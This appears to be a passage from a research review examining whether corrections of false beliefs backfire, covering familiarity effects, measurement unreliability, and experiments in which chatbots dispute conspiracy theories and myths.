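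Familiarity may matter more when someone has never heard the myth, since the first encounter adds the most familiarity. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* tested this in three experiments with 1,718 people in total, using obscure claims in the style of social media posts. The corrections were deliberately weak. They repeated the claim and added the word "FALSE" and a red cross, with no explanation that people might remember later.

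In the first experiment, people returned a week later and answered questions that relied on the claim without stating it. Swire-Thompson and colleagues report a small backfire among those who had seen only the corrections. The other two experiments varied the delay and how distracted people were while reading. Together, the three experiments provided substantial evidence against a familiarity backfire.

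An assistant therefore doesn't have much reason to avoid naming a myth when it corrects one.

### How unreliable answers can look like backfire

One likely reason researchers keep finding signs of backfire, even though it is rare, is that people's answers are unreliable. Test-retest reliability is how closely a person's two answers to the same question agree when nothing has happened in between. If it is low, many people will appear to change their minds in the wrong direction even when a correction has worked on all of them.

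Suppose that a correction truly lowers everyone's belief by 5 points on a 100-point scale. Each time people give a rating, though, it differs from their true belief by a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. The change between two ratings contains both errors, and independent errors combine as follows:

√(15² + 15²) ≈ 21 points

So the observed changes average −5 points, with a standard deviation of about 21. Someone's rating rises only if the errors push it up by more than 5 points, or about 0.24 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, this happens to about 41% of people. About 12% would appear to rise by 20 points or more, even though the correction worked on every one of them.

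The share depends on how large the errors are. In the table, people's true beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the correction lowers each one by 5 points.

| Standard deviation of the error | Test-retest reliability | People whose rating rises |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 24% |
| 15 | 0.74 | 41% |
| 25 | 0.50 | 44% |

Without any correction, half of the ratings would rise. This is why a 41% rate of apparent backfire can be good news.

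Swire-Thompson and colleagues found this pattern in their two experiments with 21 false claims, described earlier. The share of corrected people whose belief rose by at least two points out of ten ranged from about 5% to 32% across claims in the first experiment and from 3% to 34% in the second. The researchers used the control group to measure how reliable the belief ratings were for each claim. Claims with less reliable ratings seemed to backfire more often. The correlations were −0.61 and −0.73, so reliability accounted for roughly 37% and 53% of the differences between claims. No claim showed rises significantly more often among corrected people than in the control group.

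Neither a claim's importance to the participants nor its importance to society predicted how often belief in it rose after a correction. Corrections of strongly believed claims weren't more likely to seem to backfire either, and in the second experiment they were less likely to, which is what regression to the mean would produce. These results don't fit well with the theory that people defend cherished beliefs by believing them more strongly. They are also mild evidence against reactance, which should grow with the importance of the freedom at stake, although caring whether a claim is true isn't quite the same as caring about one's freedom to believe it.

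Unfamiliar claims seemed to backfire more often. One was that Marmite, the British yeast spread, is made mainly from meat. But unfamiliar claims also had less reliable ratings, so it is hard to tell whether unfamiliarity or unreliable ratings explain the difference. Many Americans presumably have no firm view about what is in Marmite and would answer almost at random both times. Once Swire-Thompson and colleagues accounted for reliability, unfamiliarity explained nothing further in the first experiment and only a little in the second.

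Random errors mostly cancel out in the average of a large group, so they can't easily produce a backfire across thousands of people. They can distort the average of a group of five conservatives much more. In an earlier review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that 81% of reported backfire effects came from single-question measures, though only half of the measures they examined used a single question.

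Asking several questions and averaging the answers reduces the error. If the errors in the example above were independent, using seven questions would reduce their standard deviation from 15 points to under 6, and the share of people for whom the correction appeared to backfire from 41% to about 27%.

### Where backfire might still happen

Some researchers maintain that corrections can backfire under certain conditions. Autry and Duarte argued in 2021 that most experiments had made the purpose of a correction too easy to understand. If somebody says that a robber was not black, listeners recognise the stereotype and see why the speaker is denying it. When somebody denies something that nobody has suggested, listeners have to think harder to understand why, and this extra thought could make the false idea more familiar.

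Autry and Duarte had people read a story that denied a detail they had no reason to expect, such as "the car was not blue". Afterwards, these readers relied on the false detail more than those whose version never mentioned it. But this finding came from a single story, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used a wider range of stories.

Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, offer another interpretation. It is odd to be told that a car was not blue when nobody said it was, so readers may infer that somebody had a reason to think so. To avoid this, the researchers wrote news reports in which a denial about the cause of an event sounded natural. In one, a football club drops its star player, and its chairman says this is not because of a failed drug test. Some readers had already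 seen the drug story, while others first met it in the denial.

The denials did not backfire when Prike and colleagues tested people immediately, or in a second experiment when they waited a week. In a third experiment, they deliberately chose situations in which people would doubt the denial, and found mixed evidence on whether it backfired. Backfiring seems plausible in some cases, such as when a politician volunteers that he is not about to resign. Believing a claim more after hearing it denied isn't necessarily irrational, because an unprompted denial from someone with a motive to lie can be evidence that the claim is true.

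This suggests that an assistant should be careful with unprompted denials, particularly with users who don't trust it. Autry and Duarte's argument doesn't fit ordinary corrections well, because a user who states a myth has given the assistant an obvious reason to deny it.

Distrust could also matter when the correction comes from political opponents. Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, cite research by Reinero and colleagues in which fact-checks were more likely to backfire when they came from the other political side. Nyhan and Reifler had found no such difference when they labelled the same articles as coming from either the New York Times or Fox News, but readers may easily overlook a small change to the name at the top of an article.

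Reactance also remains possible, because most of these experiments put little pressure on participants. The corrections gave information, often with a source, without telling them what they had to believe. The results are good evidence that a plain statement of fact rarely backfires, but much weaker evidence about a correction that scolds people or orders them to change their minds.

Wack and colleagues looked for backfire in a setting where they thought it had a fair chance of appearing. Around the 2024 Paris Olympics, they showed 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa true and false posts about the Games. Some of the false posts concerned transgender athletes, security threats and health rules, subjects on which people might feel their identity was at stake. After the Games, the participants judged some posts whose fact-checks they had already seen and some new ones.

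The fact-checks showed no sign of backfiring on the false claims. Their estimated effect on belief was close to zero, at 0.048 standard deviations. This also suggests that they did little lasting good, in line with Nyhan's point about corrections wearing off. They worked much better on true claims, improving people's judgments by 0.71 to 0.91 standard deviations.

The fact-checks did have one small unwanted effect. People who had seen a false claim in a fact-check gave higher estimates of how many of their fellow citizens would believe it, by about 0.125 standard deviations. They may have reasoned that fact-checkers only check claims some people believe.

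Other attempts to fight misinformation can also have side effects. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, also from 2026, tested short videos that teach people to recognise manipulation before they encounter it. Some viewers became less confident that they could detect manipulation, or more willing to share certain manipulative posts. These effects were mostly small and varied with context, and the videos weren't correcting anything viewers already believed.

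## Do false beliefs grow stronger when a chatbot disputes them?

They usually grow weaker. In experiments since 2024 with several thousand people, average belief in a false claim fell after a chatbot argued against it, even when the claim was a conspiracy theory that people found compelling. Many people didn't change their minds, and a few small groups ended up slightly more convinced.

The experiments in this section measured belief, not reactance. Some researchers also asked people how much they trusted AI or how they felt about a particular group, but none asked whether the chatbot made them angry or seemed to pressure them. Cox and colleagues measured anger and perceived threats to freedom, but their chatbot didn't dispute factual beliefs. The results below therefore provide much more evidence about whether corrections backfire than about why some people resist them.

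### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

This line of research began with two experiments in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, summarised the theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analysed the 2,190 people who named a real conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or above.

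Each person then had a three-round conversation of about eight minutes with the same model. In the treatment group, the model was told to "very effectively persuade" the person to give up the theory. It also received the person's rating and reasons in advance, so it could answer the evidence they relied on. The control group discussed American healthcare, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs are better. Afterwards, everyone rated the sentence again.

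Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the treatment group ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Participants in that experiment rated their belief again after ten days and after two months, and their ratings showed no significant change from those they gave straight after the conversation.

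People in the treatment group also came to believe slightly less in 15 other well-known conspiracy theories, which the chatbot may not have mentioned. If the argument had made them defensive about conspiracy theories in general, these beliefs should have grown stronger.

### Did any group end up believing more?

Costello and colleagues looked for groups whose belief rose, using a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how an effect varies with people's characteristics. Belief fell by an estimated 6.6 to 20.5 points across groups of people with similar characteristics, and by 6.7 to 13.6 points among people with minimal trust in AI.

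Belief fell less among people who called the theory "extremely important" to their personal beliefs. Estimates of the fall for this group ranged from 4.5 to 17.7 points. In a separate analysis of people at the top of the importance scale, belief fell by 5.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4. The true effect could be tiny, but it probably isn't a rise.

Reactance could explain this if it weakened corrections without reversing them. Motivated reasoning could also explain it, as could people having more evidence for theories they care about. The researchers recorded participants' politics, religion, education and several kinds of trust, but not trait reactance, so the analysis could have missed a backfire among people who are especially quick to resist pressure.

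*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two later experiments by the same researchers, with 2,193 people in total. The fall in belief, relative to the control group, was again smaller for beliefs that people considered very important (9.8 points, against 14.7 for other beliefs), although the difference was not statistically significant. Among people who said that most or all of their friends and family shared the theory, belief still fell by 7.3 points more than in the control group. This counts somewhat against the idea that people will defend any belief that ties them to their group.

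When the researchers sorted the conspiracy theories into 18 topics, average belief fell for 16 of them. It rose by 0.6 points among 17 people for MKUltra, a real CIA programme of mind-control experiments, and by 5.6 points among 14 people for the claim that COVID vaccines cause widespread serious harm. Vaccines could plausibly provoke reactance, but 14 people is a very small sample, and the comparison had no control group. In the 2024 experiments, the chatbot lowered belief in conspiracy theories about the pandemic by 11.8 points.

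Such differences can be unreliable even when they are statistically significant. In the second of the 2026 experiments, the chatbot's effect was 8.3 points larger among women than among men (p = 0.003), but the researchers found no such difference in their other three experiments.

Costello and colleagues also opened a public website, DebunkBot, where anyone can argue with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, found that 61% of users were less certain of their theory afterwards, 23% were equally certain and 17% were more certain.

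The 17% is weak evidence of backfire because the website had no control group, and ratings often rise without any correction. The users were also unusual, mostly highly educated Democrats who had chosen to visit. The site invited them to "Test your beliefs against an AI", a slogan that Dollman thinks may encourage stubbornness and trolling. Some claimed to believe that birds aren't real. About a third of those who finished didn't let researchers use their data, and they may well have been the most suspicious.

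Counting rises can also miss people whose belief grew stronger. The most common pattern on the website was a rating of 100 both before and after the conversation, and someone who starts at 100 can't give a higher rating even if the argument made her more determined. The experiments have a milder version of this problem, since their participants' ratings started at about 80 on average and had much more room to fall than to rise. But average belief fell even among the most convinced fifth of participants in *Just the Facts*.

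### Corrections without reasons, and with more pressure

The first experiment in *Just the Facts* tested which features of a conversation with GPT-4 mattered by randomly assigning 1,290 people to eight versions of it.

| Version | What was different | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: this repeated the 2024 conversation | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | The model had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
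| Concise | The model's replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| Overt | People knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | People expected a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| Abstracted Summary | The sentence people rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| Belief-First Rating | People rated the theory before giving their evidence in detail | 10.3 |
| No Facts | The model called the theory false but had instructions not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

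Only the No Facts version was clearly less effective than the baseline. Without arguments, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. Of the eight versions, this one is most like an assistant that tells our user her belief about lightning is false without explaining why. It persuaded people much less, but it didn't make them believe the theory more.

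The No Facts conversation may not have persuaded people at all. An earlier version of *Just the facts*, from 2025, described the result as a null effect, while the newer version reports a small but statistically significant fall in belief. This experiment had no control group that discussed something else. In the second experiment, belief in such a group fell by 1.4 points. If the same drift occurred in this experiment, the No Facts conversation lowered belief by only about two and a half points.

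The Overt and Adversarial versions matter most for reactance because they made the attempt to persuade obvious. People in the Overt version moved about two points less than the baseline group, which could easily be chance. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so it might have missed reactance that made the conversation somewhat less persuasive. Reactance would have had to be far stronger to cause a backfire.

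Neither version put people under much pressure, though. The model had the same instructions as in the baseline, so there was no reason to expect bossier replies. Participants also still read beforehand that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". The two versions changed what participants expected of the conversation. An assistant that tells users what they must believe could provoke more resistance.

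In January 2025, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans for *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. All of them believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory, such as that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some discussed their belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against it. A control group chatted with the model about working from home. A third group only read that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory, without any counter-arguments.

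The third group's belief fell a little, whereas it should have risen if people rebel when someone condemns their beliefs. The conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat and by 9.3 points more than the bare label, so the label lowered it by roughly 4 points more than the unrelated chat, close to the result for the No Facts conversation. Condemning a belief without giving reasons seems to be a weak correction, but it didn't backfire on average in this experiment.

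The researchers also measured how favourably people saw Jews. The conversation made no significant difference overall, but among the 266 people who started out unfavourable, ratings rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group. There was therefore no sign that disputing people's beliefs about Jews made them see Jews less favourably.

The conversation worked less well on the most antisemitic participants. Rabb and colleagues also worry that some people could see a debunking chatbot as part of the conspiracy, which would reinforce the theory, so they suggest being open about the model's goals. The Overt result is encouraging because telling people the AI would try to change their minds did little harm, if any.

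Friendliness seems to have mattered little. In *Just the Facts*, a language model rated how much each conversation relied on evidence, sources, rapport, stories and appeals to empathy. Belief fell further when the chatbot used more evidence and cited more sources, but rapport made practically no difference. The Just-the-Facts and Concise conversations contained much less rapport than the baseline and worked about as well. These ratings don't rule out that warmth helps, particularly with users who are already annoyed, but the chatbot evidently didn't need much of it to avoid a backfire.

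### Chatbots compared with written corrections

Conspiracy theories are a hard test, but most false beliefs are more like our user's belief about lightning. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, studied myths about psychology, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. The 375 participants each rated 16 myths. Some then talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which disputed the myth they believed most strongly. Others read a textbook-style passage about theirs, and a control group chatted with the model about something else. The averages below are for people who answered all four surveys.

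| Group | Before | Straight after | After 10 days | After 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot disputed the myth | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Unrelated chat | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

The chatbot lowered belief much more here than in the experiments on conspiracy theories. One likely reason is that myths about things like how much of the brain people use are rarely central to anyone's worldview. But some of the fall would have happened without any correction. The researchers chose the myth that each person had rated highest, so regression to the mean should have lowered the later ratings. Belief in the control group fell by almost 14 points over two months, about 40% as much as among people whose myth the chatbot had disputed.

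The chatbot did better than the textbook passage at first and after ten days. By two months, the difference had shrunk to about 8 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Corbett and Tangen also asked people afterwards how much they trusted AI. Those whose strongest belief the chatbot had disputed trusted AI about as much as those who had chatted with it about something harmless. People who felt that the chatbot was pushing them around would probably have trusted AI less, though trust isn't a measure of reactance.

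Other comparisons with written text have had mixed results. In a 2022 study by Altay and colleagues, a chatbot that answered people's doubts about genetically modified food did no better than a list of the same arguments. *Just the Facts* compared a full conversation with a single message written for the individual in its second experiment, which had 903 participants and used the newer GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation and by 11.8 after the single message. Costello and colleagues estimate that the message had 79% of the conversation's effect, though the true figure could be from about 58% to 101%. The single-message result matters for everyday use because a user who mentions a myth while asking about something else may read one reply and move on.

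In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) describe another pair of experiments, in which a generic text did much worse. They recruited people who already held conspiratorial views about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Both experiments began within about a week of the event, when there was little evidence to use against a theory. Some people talked to a version of Google's Gemini that argued against their theory, some read a fact-checked list of 15 pieces of information, and some debated the merits of cats and dogs.

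| Event | Participants | Extra fall compared with unrelated chat | Extra fall compared with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt on Trump | 472 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Killing of Kirk | 1,042 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

In the Trump experiment, the chatbot relied less on facts than in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It more often pointed out how little anyone knew and asked people what would count as evidence. This is compatible with the No Facts result, because explaining that a theory lacks evidence is still a reasoned argument, and the No Facts instructions ruled those out.

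The conversation raised trust in the official account by 5.1 points after Kirk's death but made no significant difference after the attempt on Trump, perhaps because there was hardly an official account then. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation didn't change support for political violence.

### Asking questions instead of disagreeing

If people mainly resist being contradicted, a chatbot that never contradicts them should have an advantage. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) built one for *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*. In street epistemology, the questioner asks people how they came to a belief and how reliable their method was, without trying to refute the belief. The chatbot asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and then what doubts they had about it.

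The study surveyed 2,036 Americans and gave one of three tasks to those who agreed with a conspiracy theory, most of whom were not completely certain of it. Some talked to the chatbot, some wrote down their reservations about the theory, and others wrote down their reasons for believing it. Average belief fell in all three groups, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

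It is unclear whether the questions had any effect. Belief fell even when people listed reasons in favour of the theory. It also fell by a similar amount when another group wrote about their doubts about food claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. The researchers had picked people who agreed with the theory, and no group only rated it twice, so some of these falls may be regression to the mean.

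None of the tasks significantly changed belief among the people most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere. Meyer and colleagues suggest that reflection might even strengthen beliefs in this group, but the changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The results also don't support the hope that questions will persuade people whom arguments can't. The researchers measured only belief, so they couldn't tell whether people found the questions less threatening than a correction.

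### Fading effects and people who leave

How long a chatbot's correction lasts seems to vary. The effect in the first 2024 experiment had hardly changed after two months, while belief in the psychology myths had begun to rise again. Rabb and colleagues contacted their participants again after about a month and estimated that 49% of the original effect remained.

That makes the correction look less lasting than it was. Among people who had discussed their antisemitic theory with the chatbot, average belief fell from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 right after it, and was 70.3 a month later, so about 80% of the drop remained. The estimated effect shrank largely because belief in the control group also fell during that month. Average belief did not rise above its starting level in any of these studies.

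The corrections didn't always carry over to new events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police caught a gunman on his property. People who had discussed the first attempt with the debunking chatbot were less likely to think the truth about the second incident would stay hidden. But in a follow-up to the Kirk experiment, Costello and colleagues found no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

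Dropouts are a bigger problem for these experiments. People may leave a conversation to escape pressure, and their beliefs afterward aren't measured. In the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of the debunking group, compared with 3 in the unrelated chat group and none in the group that read the list. The debunking group was only about twice as large as each of the others. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, about 5% of people left the full conversation, compared with 2.4% of the control group and under 1% of those who read a single message.

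It isn't clear whether some of these people were irritated. Those who dropped out of the Trump experiment had reported slightly more trust in AI than those who stayed, and in the Kirk experiment people left the debunking conversation at about the same rate as the unrelated one. Beliefs still fell when the researchers assumed that people who left hadn't changed their minds. Even if everyone who left the full conversation in *Just the Facts* had raised their rating by 20 points, the group's average would be only about one point higher.

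A more important limitation is that these experiments don't show how people react to a correction when they didn't choose to have the discussion. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss a complicated subject with an AI and had just spent several minutes explaining their views to it. A user who asks for help with a school project hasn't agreed to such a discussion and may feel more pressured by an unrequested correction.

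### When the chatbot is wrong

People's willingness to believe a chatbot is a problem when the chatbot is wrong. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some people saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 under each headline, some saw one by a human, and a control group saw none.

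ChatGPT rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed only 3, called 4 false and was unsure about 13. Its fact-checks didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones, whereas the human fact-checks improved their ability to do so by 18 percentage points.

When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, the share of people who believed it fell by about 13 percentage points. When it was unsure about a false headline, the share who believed it rose by 9 points. ChatGPT hadn't said the headline was false, so this wasn't a backfire effect. People may have taken its uncertainty as a sign that the story could be true. An assistant that hedges about a claim it should reject could likewise increase belief in that claim without provoking any reactance.

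One result does look like a backfire. Another group could choose whether to see each fact-check. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, people who chose to look were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't. But they may have looked because they already found the headline plausible. Among people who had to see every fact-check, correct verdicts on false headlines didn't significantly raise belief. DeVerna and colleagues also measured willingness to share the headlines and attitudes to AI, but not reactance.

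ChatGPT 3.5 is now an old model, and later ones have made fewer mistakes in this kind of research. A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims that GPT-4 Turbo made in the 2024 conspiracy experiments and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants in those experiments named a conspiracy that really happened, and the researchers had instructed the model to talk them out of it too. Their belief didn't fall significantly, but there were too few of them for a precise estimate. Models can also mislead people when instructed to. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the researchers told some models to argue for a conspiracy theory.

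Chatbots still make mistakes about recent news. In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before his death. A user who disputed that claim would have been right to keep disagreeing.

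## Who resists a chatbot's correction, and is it reactance?

Belief falls on average after a chatbot's correction, but many people don't change their minds. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, 474 of the 1,058 people who explained their reaction to the chatbot's arguments had kept the same belief rating or raised it. Some people who resist chatbots are plainly angry, as reactance theory would predict. But none of the chatbot studies so far shows that reactance made a correction backfire, and the two studies that report a lot of backfire provide much weaker evidence than their headline figures suggest.

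### Who stays unconvinced

People who distrust AI are harder to persuade. Costello and colleagues combined three of their experiments, in which 2,594 people rated their trust in new AI technologies from 1 to 7 before describing a conspiracy theory they believed. For each extra point of trust, the chatbot lowered belief by about 2.1 points more. Among people one standard deviation below the average in trust, it still lowered belief by 10.7 points, so distrust weakened the correction without reversing it.

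The chatbot also had less effect on people who thought the counter-arguments they had heard before were weak. How often people had heard such arguments made no detectable difference.

Open-mindedness may matter too. In the first 2024 experiment, the chatbot's effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase in people's willingness to revise their beliefs in response to evidence. The researchers measured this trait about 12 days after the conversation, so changing their minds might have led people to describe themselves as more open-minded. That is somewhat unlikely, since the treatment and control groups had similar scores.

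None of these characteristics is trait reactance. Someone may distrust AI because it makes mistakes, without minding pressure at all.

Costello and colleagues also asked the 474 people why they hadn't found the chatbot persuasive. A language model then sorted the answers using 15 labels, nine of them for criticisms. People complained that the evidence was thin, the replies lacked depth, or the AI was biased or untrustworthy. Thin evidence is a reason to keep a belief even without pressure to change it. A complaint about bias is harder to interpret, because people may make it whether or not they feel pressured.

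The wording of the question limits what these answers can show. Respondents were asked what was wrong with the chatbot's comments, so someone who mainly felt pressured might still have criticised the evidence.

The same person can make both kinds of complaint. Dollman, who argued with the public DebunkBot about the origins of COVID-19, found its tone "a little too faux-friendly" and its answers evasive. The reply he found most convincing came late in the conversation, after he asked for the most damaging piece of evidence against the theory that the virus leaked from a laboratory. He suspects that the people researchers most want to reach would find the tone patronising, though he is very unsure.

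### Anger at being argued with by a machine

Pete Brown, Claire Wardle and David Scales examined resistance more closely in *'Stupid robot' or 'enlightening, smart technology'?* (2026), using the published transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy research. The chatbot's messages alone total 1.4 million words. The researchers combined statistical modelling with thematic analysis, which involves reading the conversations and grouping what people write into recurring themes, to study how participants judged, engaged with and resisted the chatbot. They found that resistance played a central role among the people most invested in their theory.

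*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) gives examples from this analysis. Some of the unconvinced participants simply said they hadn't changed their minds. Others were furious at having to argue with a machine. One wrote "I can't argue with a computer", and another was sick of talking to "a pile of wires and electrical impulses".

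Other participants thought the chatbot was naive and accused it of believing whatever it had read, or of seeing the world as "sunshine and rainbows". Wardle and colleagues call this negative anthropomorphism, which means attributing unflattering human qualities to a machine and using them to dismiss its arguments. Some people instead claimed that liberals program all AI chatbots.

The angry messages look most like reactance. Calling the chatbot naive need not be reactance, because a person who thinks it trusts official sources too readily has a reason to discount its evidence even if they feel free to disagree. *RESPER* (2021), a study of how people resist persuasion in conversations, separates attacks on the source from counter-arguments, sceptical questions and self-assertion. The charges of naivety and liberal bias are both attacks on the source under that scheme, and such attacks can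 come from reactance or from ordinary distrust.

A bossy tone probably wasn't the main cause of the anger. Wardle and colleagues observe that the chatbot often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that relies on open questions, affirmation and reflecting back what the person said. People can still resent a polite attempt to change their minds, especially if they think the politeness is a tactic.

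### Were the angry participants more convinced afterwards?

Wardle and colleagues argue that these participants' beliefs may have become stronger, so counting them as unpersuaded isn't enough. They cite Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of reactance in support. They also worry that a bad experience with one persuasive chatbot could make people distrust others, and they recommend follow-up interviews and repeated measurements to find out.

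The concern that corrections reinforce the beliefs they target is reasonable, but the argument shows only that they could. Rains's meta-analysis can't show what happened to the beliefs of someone who told a chatbot to "take a hike", and Wardle and colleagues don't report belief ratings for the angry participants.

The transcripts show that some people were angry, and they could show which reply angered them, but not what these people would have believed without the conversation.

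Researchers could start by matching the angry messages to the belief ratings from the same experiments. A rise in the angry participants' average rating would be a warning sign, but there would be no obvious control group. People who chatted about cats and dogs never had their conspiracy theory challenged, so nobody knows which of them would have become angry. Researchers might be able to predict this from answers everyone gave beforehand, and then compare the people most likely to get angry in both groups.

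Even a clear link between anger and unchanged beliefs wouldn't show that anger kept people from changing their minds, because people who are very sure of a theory may be both angrier and harder to persuade. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) faced a similar problem. Its researchers built an AI agent that tried to push people towards a negative belief, and they coded all 1,927 messages that 238 of the participants wrote in reply. Because the participants chose how to respond, the researchers rightly did not conclude that any way of responding caused people to resist.

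### Hardening over defence spending

One study reports that people moved away from what a chatbot argued. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 American adults to rate how much the government should spend on defence, from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase). Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots and rated their preference again. One chatbot argued for lower spending, one argued for higher spending and one stayed neutral.

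Wise and colleagues report that a third of conservatives and over half of liberals resisted the chatbot that opposed their politics and became more attached to their original position. The researchers suggest that chatbots may backfire more often when they argue from values than when they correct facts.

Defence spending is a matter of preference, so there was no false belief to correct, and the result could at most be a boomerang effect. The neutral chatbot is a fair baseline for measuring the effect of arguing a side, though there was no group without a chatbot. Measured against that baseline, there is little sign of a boomerang.

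| Participants | Moved away from the opposing chatbot's goal | Moved the same way with the neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, with the chatbot for lower spending | 12 of 35 (34%) | 9 of 35 (26%) |
| Liberals, with the chatbot for higher spending | 7 of 62 (11%) | 9 of 68 (13%) |

The difference among conservatives is three people, which could easily be chance. Even the figure of 12 is uncertain, because according to another passage, eight of those 12 chose a lower spending preference. Liberals moved in the wrong direction slightly less often with the opposing chatbot than with the neutral one. Of the 62 liberals who talked to the opposing chatbot, 23 moved towards its position, compared with 9 of the 68 who had the neutral conversation.

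The claim that over half of liberals backfired refers to 32 people whose ratings did not change. Wise and colleagues counted them as backfiring because these participants argued passionately and restated their views. They say these participants couldn't go any lower on the scale, but one of their main examples had chosen 5 and had plenty of room to move down.

Some real shifts away from the chatbot's position also had little to do with resistance. One conservative took up the chatbot's suggestion that money saved on the military could help with border security, and then wanted to spend more on defence. A moderate agreed with the case for lower spending but chose a higher number, apparently after misreading the scale.

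It is also unclear whether the chatbots opposed people's values. Both persuasive chatbots were instructed to appeal to fiscal conservatism, so a conservative talking to the chatbot arguing for lower spending heard a conservative argument for a conclusion they may have disliked.

The conversations provoked anger, and one man swore repeatedly at the chatbot. But some of the most hostile conservatives had been talking to the neutral chatbot, which wasn't supposed to persuade them of anything. Wise and colleagues think these people were annoyed because it wouldn't take their side. The researchers didn't measure perceived threats to freedom, so nobody can tell how much of the anger was reactance.

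The angriest people may also be missing from the results. Wise and colleagues recruited 514 people and left out 178 who had connection problems, wrote too few messages or didn't finish the survey.

### The 39.3% backfire rate

*When Truth Misleads* (Müller and Holzinger, 2026) reports a much more alarming rate of backfire, at 39.3% of observations after standard fact-checks and 13.6% after corrections that take account of how people decide what to trust. Assistant designers might reasonably conclude that plain corrections are dangerous.

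The participants were 45 Austrian university students, and no chatbot was involved. Students in the first group read a short summary of the scientific evidence. Those in the second read how people with different outlooks, such as physicists and supporters of alternative medicine, see the claim, and then looked for common ground and hidden assumptions. A control group wrote down their own arguments for and against the claim. Everyone rated the claim from 0 to 10 before and after the task.

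Müller and Holzinger counted any movement away from the correct answer as a backfire, even a single point. In the control group, 25.9% of observations also counted as backfires, although those students had read no correction. With 56 observations in one group and 58 in the other, chance could produce a gap like the one between 39.3% and 25.9%. The average changes in the three groups did not differ significantly either.

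The analysis includes 158 changes in belief, which is puzzling because there should be at most 135 if 45 students each judged three claims.

A bigger problem is how the researchers scored the claims. The table shows the average movement towards what they treated as the correct answer.

| Claim | Standard fact-check | Adapted style | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G seriously damages health | +1.00 | −0.12 | +0.32 |
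| City trees significantly reduce local air pollution | −0.68 | +0.25 | −0.53 |
| Vaccines alter human genetic material | −1.42 | −0.18 | −0.20 |

The vaccine claim is false, and students read that in the fact-check. But the analysis treats the claim as true, so a student who accepted the correction and lowered her rating from 6 to 2 would count as a backfire. If the appendix gives the wording students saw, the −1.42 should be +1.42, which would mean the standard fact-check clearly worked.

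Correcting the sign for the vaccine claim changes the overall result. The reported averages across all three claims were −0.39 for the standard fact-check, 0.00 for the adapted style and −0.14 for the control group. After the correction, they are about +0.57, +0.09 and 0.00.

The claim about trees has a similar problem. The researchers scored it as true, but the fact-check said that trees have a limited effect and can even make pollution worse in narrow streets. A student who believed the fact-check might reasonably lower her rating of a claim that trees "significantly" reduce pollution. Only the 5G claim gives a straightforward test, and the standard fact-check did best on it.

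The adapted style's low backfire rate is also weak evidence of successful correction, because a correction that changed no ratings would have a backfire rate of zero. Students who used the adapted style hardly changed their ratings on average, and their changes varied much less than those of students who read the standard fact-check.

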